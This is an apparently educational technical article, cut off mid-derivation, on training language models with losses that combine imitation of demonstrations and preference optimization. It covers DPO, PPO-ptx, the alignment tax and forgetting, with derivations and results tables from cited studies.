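# Single-Stage Losses That Combine Supervised Imitation with Preference Optimization

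## Demonstrations, comparisons and the losses that learn from them

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, then adapt it to answering requests in a phase called post-training. Much of post-training uses two kinds of feedback. A demonstration is an example response for the model to imitate, written by a person or another model. A comparison is a judgment that one response to a prompt, called the chosen response, is better than another, called the rejected response. Developers usually train on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss. A single-stage loss is a weighted sum of an imitation loss and a preference objective, so the model learns from both kinds of feedback in the same training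 run.

### One prompt, two kinds of feedback

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts, and one of their examples illustrates both demonstrations and comparisons. A 20-year-old man writes that he is nervous about his first ever date, a bike ride to the beach the next day, and asks for tips. His own summary of the post, which begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified", is a demonstration. A model trained only on demonstrations produced a summary about "a date with a girl I met a few days ago". The summary from a model trained further on comparisons included that the date was his first, that it was the next day and that he was nervous. If a labeler reads the post and picks the fuller of these two model summaries, that choice is a comparison.

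The demonstration specifies every token of a text but doesn't mark which of the text's features matter. The comparison contains far less information, only a choice between two texts, but that choice is a judgment of quality. It doesn't show what an ideal summary would look like or whether either candidate is good. Comparisons are also often easier to collect. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that qualities such as tone or harmlessness are hard to specify with one correct response, while people can readily choose between two candidates.

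### The imitation loss

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a target text of $T$ tokens, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that text. The imitation loss is the negative log-likelihood of the target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imit}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

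Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on this loss with demonstrations as targets. It applies the pretraining loss to different data, with the prompt tokens masked out so that the model learns to produce answers and not users' questions (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

The loss falls whenever the model gives more probability to the next target token. Because probabilities sum to one, the other tokens together must lose the same amount, and the loss's main weakness is how it distributes that reduction. At each position, gradient descent lowers the score of each non-target token in proportion to the probability the model currently gives it. Suppose the target word is "beach" and the model gives equal probability to "seaside" and "cinema". Both scores are pushed down equally, although one word is a near-synonym and the other is false. Stiennon and colleagues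 made the more general complaint that maximum likelihood treats an invented fact and a harmless choice between synonyms alike, and that it rewards probability placed on poor demonstrations. Maximum likelihood also doesn't teach the model that some wrong outputs are worse than others because, as *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) points out, incorrect outputs never appear in the training data.

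Another gap is that during training the model predicts each token after a correct prefix, but in use it must continue from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) discuss this mismatch, usually called exposure bias, in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*.

Two studies found that likelihood and quality can diverge. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on demonstrations for 16 passes over the data. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after the first pass, but human ratings of the model's answers kept improving with further passes. Stiennon and colleagues tested whether the log-probability of a summary under their supervised models could predict which of two summaries a labeler would prefer. On pairs from their best models,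 it did no better than chance, while a model trained on comparisons was right 62% of the time.

### From comparisons to a reward

To learn from comparisons one needs a link between a choice and a number. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

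$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. A reward model is a network, usually a language model with a new output layer, that estimates $r$ from data. Developers fit it by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

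averaged over the comparisons. If the network ranks the chosen response 2 points higher, the loss is about 0.13; if it ranks the pair the wrong way round by the same amount, the loss is about 2.13.

Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes nothing in these formulas. Comparisons therefore identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues stress, and the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the reward so that their labelers' demonstrations scored zero on average. The comparison labels are also noisy, since labelers in the same study agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

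A model that simply maximized the learned reward would soon exploit the reward model's errors. The standard objective therefore charges for departures from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model (a policy being, in the language of reinforcement learning, a rule for choosing outputs):

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

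The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used it to keep the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep the outputs close to those on which the reward model trained. They also varied $\beta$, since a smaller value allows heavier optimization against the reward model. Light optimization improved the summaries, but labelers liked them less as optimization increased, until a higher predicted reward went with a lower human preference.

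Optimizing this objective normally requires reinforcement learning, because the model must generate responses before the reward model can score them. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can reach the same optimum without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. Their derivation of DPO is short. Putting the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective above into

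$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator does not sum to one over all responses, but dividing it by its sum $Z(x)$ makes it a probability distribution. The expression is then a negative KL divergence from that distribution, plus a term that the policy cannot affect. It is largest when the divergence is zero, so the optimal policy is

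$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response. Solving for the reward instead gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term in $Z(x)$ cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training and taking the negative log-likelihood of the observed choices yields the DPO loss:

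$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big), \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

This is the reward-model loss with a log-ratio of probabilities in place of the reward. A gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs the model still ranks wrongly. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, removing this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

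The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two log-ratios. Suppose that during training the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 5 and that of the rejected response falls by 20. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.20, even though the model has become less likely to produce the chosen response. Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that this happens in real runs. The effect, known as likelihood displacement, is one reason to add an imitation term to DPO.

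### The usual sequence

Ouyang and colleagues set the pattern for combining demonstrations and comparisons when they trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts, and then ran PPO on 31,000 prompts, using the fine-tuned model as both the starting point and the reference policy. DPO keeps the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) step but merges reward modeling and PPO into one step. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model as the reference if one exists, and otherwise train a reference model on the chosen responses.

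There are practical reasons for this order. Labelers need plausible responses to compare, and most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT were between outputs of supervised models. Comparisons may also be more useful later in training. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) found that reinforcement learning on comparisons was more efficient than further imitation once the model had reached a certain quality. That result comes from one task, and the evidence on shorter summaries is incomplete. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, so it is unclear how much of their gains came from the kind of feedback and how much from the labor spent on it.

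Later recipes have more stages. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe that trains a model on about a million instruction examples, then on about a million preference pairs, and then with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. By 2026 several developers were training specialist models separately and distilling them into one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe the strongest current systems as coordinated multi-stage pipelines. A single-stage loss is therefore more likely to replace one or two steps than the whole pipeline.

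Even in the plain sequence, training already strikes a balance between demonstrations and comparisons. The formula for the optimal policy gives, for any two responses $a$ and $b$,

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,a) - r(x,b)}{\beta}.$$

The demonstrations influence the optimal policy through the reference policy, the comparisons influence it through the reward, and $\beta$ sets their relative weight. Suppose the SFT model favors a terse summary over a fuller one by ten to one, but the fuller one has a reward 1 point higher. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy still favors the terse summary, by about 3.7 to one. At $\beta = 0.1$, it favors the fuller one by about 2,200 to one. The two are equally likely at $\beta \approx 0.43$.

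The KL penalty nevertheless differs from an imitation loss. It is computed on text that the model itself generates, and it penalizes omissions only lightly. If a policy dropped outputs that held half of the reference policy's probability mass and kept the rest in the same proportions, the divergence would be just 0.69. An imitation loss is computed on the demonstrations and grows without limit as the probability of any one of them approaches zero. The penalty also preserves whatever the SFT model learned, including its errors, while an imitation term keeps training the model on the target texts.

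### The general single-stage loss

A single-stage loss has the form

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{imit}}(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is a preference loss such as DPO's, or the negative of a regularized reward, and $\lambda$ is the mixing weight, which multiplies the imitation term here. The boundary that disappears is the one between imitation and preference training. Rafailov and colleagues also call DPO a single-stage method, but they mean that it does without a separate reward model.

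The versions in use differ in four ways. The first is the text they imitate, which may be a separate set of demonstrations, the chosen responses from the comparisons or, in the PPO variant PPO-ptx, ordinary pretraining text. The second is how they score the comparisons, which may be with a reward model, DPO's log-ratios or the odds ratio used in odds-ratio preference optimization (ORPO). The third is whether they keep a reference policy, which ORPO drops. The fourth is which term the weight multiplies. An imitation loss plus 0.1 times a preference loss is minimized by the same policy as the preference loss plus 10 times the imitation loss, so a reported weight means little unless the reader knows which term it multiplies. Even then, the relative size of the two gradients depends on much besides the weight.

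The choice of preference term also affects what data training needs. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO in its common form both use stored responses, so a trainer can compute both losses on one batch. PPO needs fresh samples from the model, so combining it with imitation requires a second stream of data.

### Early mixed objectives

Sums of this kind predate both DPO and the use of human comparisons to train large language models. Google's 2016 translation system combined the log-likelihood of reference translations, weighted by 0.017, with an expected reward for overlap with those translations. The stated purpose of the likelihood term was to stabilize training. On English to French, the refined model gained about one point of BLEU, the standard automatic score for translation, but human raters scored it 4.44 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 4.46 before. The engineers left the refinement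 out of their experiments on production data. They compared the mixed objective only with likelihood training, not with the reward alone, so the results don't show what the likelihood term contributed.

Paulus and colleagues did make that comparison, in news summarization. They put a weight of 0.9984 on a reward based on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, and the remaining 0.0016 on the imitation loss. Human raters scored summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10:

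| Training objective | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone gave the highest ROUGE overlap score but the least readable summaries, many of which ended in fragments. Adding a likelihood term with a nominal weight below 0.002 fixed this and lowered the score by about one point. Both models trained on reward started from the likelihood-trained model, so all three learned by imitation, and the mixed objective was a second stage of training that did not replace the first.

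### Two senses of conflict

In both of these systems the reward measured similarity to the reference text, so the demonstration always earned the highest possible score. Human labelers, however, may prefer another response to the demonstration. Data conflict arises when demonstrations and comparisons favor different behavior on the same prompts. With the Reddit summaries, for example, labelers preferred those of the largest model trained on comparisons to the posters' own about 65% of the time, even after an adjustment for length. The posters had written for other forum users, while the labelers judged how faithfully a summary conveyed the post to someone who could not read it. An imitation loss on the posters' summaries therefore trains the model to produce text that labelers often judge to be worse.

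Gradient conflict is a matter of optimization: two loss terms push the parameters in opposing directions, whether or not the data disagree. It can occur even when the imitated text is the chosen response, so that the two sources agree completely. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The imitation loss moves the parameters along $g_w$, and DPO moves them along $g_w - g_l$. These directions oppose each other when

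$$g_w \cdot g_l > \|g_w\|^2,$$

which can happen when the two responses share much of their wording and the rejected one has the larger gradient. A small DPO step then lowers the probability of the chosen response, while the imitation term raises it.

The two gradients can also agree when the data conflict. Suppose that a model answers the post about the beach by writing another forum post. A reward model trained on comparisons would score almost any summary above that, and an imitation loss on the poster's summary also moves the model toward summarizing. The gradients conflict later, once the model summarizes competently and the remaining question is whether the summary should be terse or full.

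## Adding a pretraining term to reinforcement learning

In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO made GPT-3 worse at reading comprehension, translation and other tasks it could already do. To limit the damage, they used a single-stage loss that combined PPO with continued training on ordinary pretraining text, rather than on demonstrations. They called this method PPO-ptx, and the name InstructGPT usually refers to the models they trained with it.

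### The objective and one update

PPO-ptx maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{RL}},\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

The first bracket contains the reward and KL penalty of ordinary PPO, averaged over customers' prompts $x$ and the model's own responses $y$. In the second term, $z$ is a random passage from GPT-3's pretraining data and $\gamma$ is the term's coefficient. Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives ordinary PPO. Negating the objective gives a single-stage loss in which $\gamma$ is the mixing weight on the imitation loss.

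Each round of training starts with 512 prompts. The current policy writes a response to each one, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters scores the responses. The trainer subtracts the KL penalty token by token, with $\beta = 0.02$. A further network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect, and the gap between actual and expected reward is the advantage, $A(x,y)$. The trainer then divides the responses into eight minibatches of 64. For each minibatch it computes the PPO gradient, then the gradient of the pretraining term, and adds the two before changing the parameters. Leaving aside PPO's limit on the size of a step, the sum is

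$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

The PPO and pretraining terms both adjust the log-probability of text. PPO raises or lowers the probability of text the model has just written, depending on the sign of the advantage. The pretraining term always raises the probability of text from the pretraining data, regardless of its quality.

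Ouyang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining passages for every response, or 512 passages for each minibatch of 64 responses. With $\gamma$ fixed, using more passages makes the term's gradient less noisy without increasing the term's weight. With four passages per response, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training, which the term was meant to prevent. Thirty-two gave better human ratings in preliminary tests but made training several times slower. They chose eight as a compromise, which doubled the training time compared with plain PPO.

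### The alignment tax and how much of it the term removed

The performance drops that prompted the pretraining term appeared on four public benchmarks. In SQuAD and DROP, the model answers questions about a paragraph. Some SQuAD questions have no answer in the paragraph, and many DROP questions require counting or comparing numbers. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short scene. The fourth benchmark tests translation from French to English. These scores are for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. Few-shot prompts contain worked examples, unlike zero-shot prompts.

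| Benchmark | Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| | few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| | few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| | few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
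| | few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Ouyang and colleagues called such losses an alignment tax, meaning ability that a developer gives up to get a better-behaved model. They worried that a high tax would give people a reason to prefer capable but unaligned models.

With few-shot prompts, the pretraining term recovered all of the performance PPO had lost on SQuAD and about three quarters of the loss on DROP and translation. On HellaSwag, it raised the model's score above GPT-3's. The zero-shot results are less consistent. On DROP, the term recovered only about 15% of the loss. A model trained only on demonstrations (SFT) had already lost almost as much as PPO, so much of the zero-shot loss on DROP probably comes from imitating demonstrations rather than from reinforcement learning. The comparison is loose, though, because PPO started from a different supervised model, which had made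 just two passes over the demonstrations with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

Some of the alignment tax may also come from a change of style. F1 measures word overlap with a short reference answer, so a correct but wordy answer scores badly, and InstructGPT tended to hedge at length on simple questions. HellaSwag scores depend only on which continuation the model assigns the highest probability, and they fell by only three or four points under PPO. The benchmark scores alone can't separate lost ability from changed style.

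### What γ trades off

Ouyang and colleagues chose $\gamma$ by varying it on their smallest model, which has 1.3 billion parameters. Values of 20 or more reversed the drops in performance on SQuAD and DROP. The reward model's score on held-out prompts fell as $\gamma$ rose, but the fall was small at 27.8, and the same value worked at all three model sizes.

The simpler remedy of raising $\beta$, which holds the policy closer to where it began, failed on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. With $\gamma$ at zero and the original GPT-3 as the reference policy, SQuAD and DROP scores did not recover even at $\beta = 2.0$, a hundred times the usual value, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the KL penalty compares the two models only on responses to the training prompts, which were over 96% English and included few reading-comprehension questions. The policy can stay close to GPT-3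 on those prompts and still drift on French sentences that are not among them. Pretraining text is far more varied. The KL penalty was still useful alongside the pretraining term, as human ratings were best with $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

The pretraining term also made PPO less sensitive to the learning rate. Without it, every run of the two smaller models above a certain learning rate diverged. But the term did not prevent forgetting entirely. In a training run twice as long, the smallest model's scores on DROP and SQuAD started above GPT-3's and fell slightly below them.

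Adding the pretraining term caused no large change in labelers' preferences, and their ratings barely changed with the exact value of $\gamma$. The larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than plain PPO on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3. The drawback is clearer on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The largest model's share of truthful answers was 4, 6 and 33 percentage points lower with the pretraining term under the three prompt formats. In the plain question-and-answer format, the smallest model's share was 55% under PPO but 30% under PPO-ptx, about the same as GPT-3's. A developer who tracked only labeler preference and the four benchmarks above would have missed this drop. Web text repeats many misconceptions, and a term that rewards imitating it may well bring some of them back.

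The coefficient $\gamma$ weighs the preference learned from comparisons against abilities and habits from pretraining, not against the labelers' demonstrations, which the pretraining term doesn't include. Those habits can interfere with following instructions. When a French prompt asked for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments, presumably because the web contains many lists of such assignments. The pretraining term works against following the instruction when it raises the probability of those lists, but only weakly, because few passages in a broad sample of the web look like a customer's request.

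### From web text to curated examples

Later developers kept the idea but used different training text. For Kimi K2, a large open-weight model from 2025, Moonshot AI added what it still called a PTX loss to reinforcement learning, but computed it on hand-selected, high-quality samples. The company wanted to keep the model from forgetting valuable data while it trained on many tasks at once, and from overfitting to the limited set of tasks with rewards. Moonshot says the loss substantially improved generalization but gives no figure.

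If the added term uses curated examples instead of web text, it can conflict with the reward. A random web passage rarely answers the kind of prompt that the reward model scores, so the two terms mostly act on different inputs. A curated response does answer such a prompt, and the reward may favor another answer. The term's weight then controls the tradeoff between demonstrated and rewarded behavior. A curated set also covers less, because it protects only what its curators thought of, whereas the web contains French even if nobody chose to include it. And a small set repeats during a long run, so the model can memorize it.

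*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) moves further from the original. It trains a reasoning model with a variant of PPO and an imitation loss on the model's own correct answers from the current round. The imitation loss was expected to make better use of successes and to anchor the policy, which would discourage it from exploiting flaws in the reward. Such a loss can't restore a forgotten skill, because it uses only what the model already produces on the training tasks. Its effect on the gradient is close to that of giving correct answers a larger advantage.

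Other recent methods adjust the weight during training. In its survey of related work, *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats PPO-ptx as an early member of a family that now includes SRFT and CHORD. SRFT weights the supervised and reinforcement terms by the entropy of the model's predictions, while CHORD gives expert demonstrations a weight that changes during reinforcement learning.

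### Whether reinforcement learning still needs the term

In 2025 two groups found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised training. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time: following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). They then measured accuracy on the other tasks, on mathematics and on two safety tests. In the supervised runs, the models learned to imitate correct answers from a much larger model. The reinforcement runs used GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Gain is the improvement on the trained task in percentage points, and drop is the average decrease on the others.

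| Model | Trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference in forgetting to on-policy data, meaning text that the current model generates. The KL penalty does not explain it, because GRPO without the penalty kept old abilities about as well, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Imitating the initial model's answers did not prevent forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass over the data removed most of it. A high learning rate also accounts for some of the forgetting in supervised training. At a rate ten times lower,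 supervised training on self-generated answers caused less forgetting but did not reach the same accuracy on the trained task.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) reached a similar result in *RL's Razor*. They trained dozens of models under different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between performance on a new task and on old ones. Reinforcement learning achieved better trade-offs without any KL penalty in the objective. They explain that many policies solve a given task, and that reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting model because it only reweights answers the model already gives. Imitation moves the model toward the policy that produced the examples, however distant it is. In their experiments, the KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on the new task, predicted forgetting. A fitted curve explained 96% of the variance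 in forgetting in a toy problem with images of digits and 71% in language models.

In the toy problem they could also calculate which correct labels were closest to the original model's predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So the content of the imitated data matters more than the use of an imitation loss. Chen and colleagues agree about on-policy data but found that KL divergence did not always predict forgetting in their experiments.

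These results are hard to reconcile with InstructGPT, where PPO also trained on the model's own text but few-shot SQuAD performance still fell by 18 points. One obvious difference is the reward. Chen and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded correct answers to checkable tasks, and a model can improve at those without changing how it writes. A reward model trained on comparisons rewards tone, length and caution, which affect nearly every response. The newer experiments also started from models that already followed instructions, and none of the language models had more than 8 billion parameters. These experiments show that training on on-policy text can do little damage to existing abilities, but they did not test the setting in which the alignment tax appeared.

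Models can still lose abilities when trained with checkable rewards. Phan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen image-and-text model with rewards only for reasoning, and its score on a perception task fell by 7%. Several public reasoning models also did worse than their base models on tests of perception and robustness. They argue that a KL penalty doesn't guarantee retention because it applies only to the current task, which matches the results of the InstructGPT sweep.

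Their remedy, RECAP, brings general data back into training, including an instruction dataset with an ordinary imitation loss, and adjusts each objective's weight during training. An objective gets more weight while its loss is still falling or fluctuating, and less once it has leveled off. With RECAP, the model finished 2% above its base on the perception task. At the default setting, an objective whose average loss has just halved gets only about 22% more weight than an equally noisy one that has stopped improving, so the replayed data may account for much of the benefit.

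The amount of training probably matters too. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found little forgetting when instruction-following models received a small amount of further reasoning training, whether through supervised learning or reinforcement learning. With large amounts of data, no single factor explained how much the models forgot.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) trains unfinished pretraining checkpoints on mathematics. Reinforcement learning alone preserved the model's other abilities, while every recipe with a separate supervised stage lowered scores on them by 5 to 8 points. Running the supervised loss and reinforcement learning together in a single stage avoided this drop. Here reinforcement learning protected the model from the effects of imitation, the reverse of the two terms' roles in the method from Ouyang's group.

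### How much old text preserves

If a developer does add old text, how much of the old behavior survives? Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, give an exact answer for a very simple model. It produces an old kind of output with probability $w$ and a new kind with probability $1-w$. It already imitates each kind perfectly, so $w$ is all that remains to learn. Let a fraction $\rho$ of the training text be old. If the two kinds never overlap, the imitation loss is, up to a constant,

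$$-\rho \log w - (1-\rho)\log(1-w).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w = \rho$, so a model that trains on 10% old text ends up producing the old behavior 10% of the time. With no old text, the loss is $-\log(1-w)$, which is smallest at $w = 0$, so the model stops producing a behavior that it could still reproduce perfectly. The same minima hold when the two kinds of text overlap, as long as they aren't identical. Adding $\lambda$ times an imitation loss on old text to an imitation loss on new text is equivalent to a replay fraction of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, or about 9% for $\lambda = 0.1$.

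For reinforcement learning, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan analyze a policy that moves toward a target distribution in which the old behavior has a fixed share. The optimal policy keeps that share, and when the two behaviors are far apart, training on the new one barely disturbs the old. But this result assumes that the target contains the old behavior, and in PPO the reward helps determine the target. At $\beta = 0.02$, the formula for the optimal policy divides a response's odds by $e^{50}$ if it scores one point lower. If the reward model gives the old behavior a low score on a prompt, the optimal PPO policy nearly eliminates that behavior there.

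Their version of reinforcement learning also uses replay differently, reweighting the added samples so that the objective stays the same and only the sampling improves. Suppose the old behavior has fallen to 1% of the model's output. A minibatch of 64 responses then contains no examples of it about 53% of the time, so the update is computed without any. Replacing 5% of the samples with old ones cuts that figure to about 2%. PPO-ptx adds the likelihood of old text to the objective without such a correction, which changes which policy is best.

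The two-mode model leaves out prompts, which limits how well its proportions apply to language models. A language model can distinguish a French sentence that needs translating from a request for a story, so keeping one skill need not take probability from the other. The strict trade-off applies where old and new behavior compete on the same prompt. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that a large enough model can learn new data without changing its predictions on old data, provided the loss includes the old data. Its experiments add a replay loss with weight $\lambda$ to the loss on the new task and show that samples from the model itself can replace real pretraining text. Developers who fine-tune an open-weight model can therefore use a term like the one in PPO-ptx without access to the model's pretraining data.

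Direct preference losses may need a pretraining term more than PPO does. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the reference policy, on stored pairs of correct and incorrect answers. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as supervised training, while a simple reinforcement method that trained only on the model's own correct answers caused as little as GRPO. Learning from rejected responses did not reduce forgetting when the model trained on stored text, as it usually does in DPO.

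## What an imitation term does to a direct preference loss

Because DPO never samples from the model, its loss doesn't register which other responses the model becomes likely to produce. A common remedy is to add an imitation loss on the chosen responses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

The imitation term needs no new data and almost no extra computation, because DPO already calculates the log-probability of the chosen response. The term changes which policies minimize the loss and the direction of each training step.

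### What one comparison leaves open

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give an example with three possible responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The data consist of one comparison, in which $a$ is chosen over $b$, and nobody has rated $c$. Because the reference gives $a$ and $b$ the same probability, the DPO loss is

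$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

Setting $\pi(b)$ to zero minimizes this loss for any positive value of $\pi(a)$. A policy that answers $a$ half the time and $c$ half the time therefore has the same loss as one that always answers $a$. If we add any positive multiple of $-\log \pi(a)$, only the policy that always answers $a$ minimizes the combined loss.

The reference policy doesn't prevent this, even though it gave $c$ a probability of only 0.1. DPO compares the policy with the reference only on the two responses in the pair. The KL-penalized objective behind DPO covers $c$ too, but its optimum depends on the reward of $c$, which the comparison doesn't determine. If $r(c)$ exceeded $r(a)$ by about $1.5\beta$, the optimal policy would give $a$ and $c$ equal probability.

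The example assumes that $c$ is a bad response. If $c$ had been the best of the three, the imitation term would still have eliminated it. The term builds in pessimism about unrated responses, which helps only if most of them are worse than the chosen ones.

How the model computes probabilities determines which of the tied policies training reaches. If each response had its own adjustable score, a DPO step would raise the score of $a$, lower the score of $b$ by the same amount and leave $c$ unchanged. The probability of $a$ would then approach one without any imitation term. In a language model, all responses share parameters, so a step computed from $a$ and $b$ also changes the score of $c$.

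### The gradient with and without imitation

As before, write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Let $m = h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)$ be the margin in the DPO loss, and let $u = \sigma(-\beta m)$. This weight starts at one half, when the model still equals the reference policy, and shrinks as the margin grows. Gradient descent moves the parameters along

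$$\beta u\,(g_w - g_l) \quad \text{for DPO alone}, \qquad (\beta u + \lambda)\, g_w - \beta u\, g_l \quad \text{with the imitation term}.$$

With the imitation term, a small step changes the log-probability of the chosen response in proportion to

$$\beta u\left(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right) + \lambda \|g_w\|^2.$$

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, derive the same expression for continuous training on a single pair. The second part is never negative, so the imitation term always pushes the chosen response upward. Whether it wins depends on its weight. The log-probability rises only if

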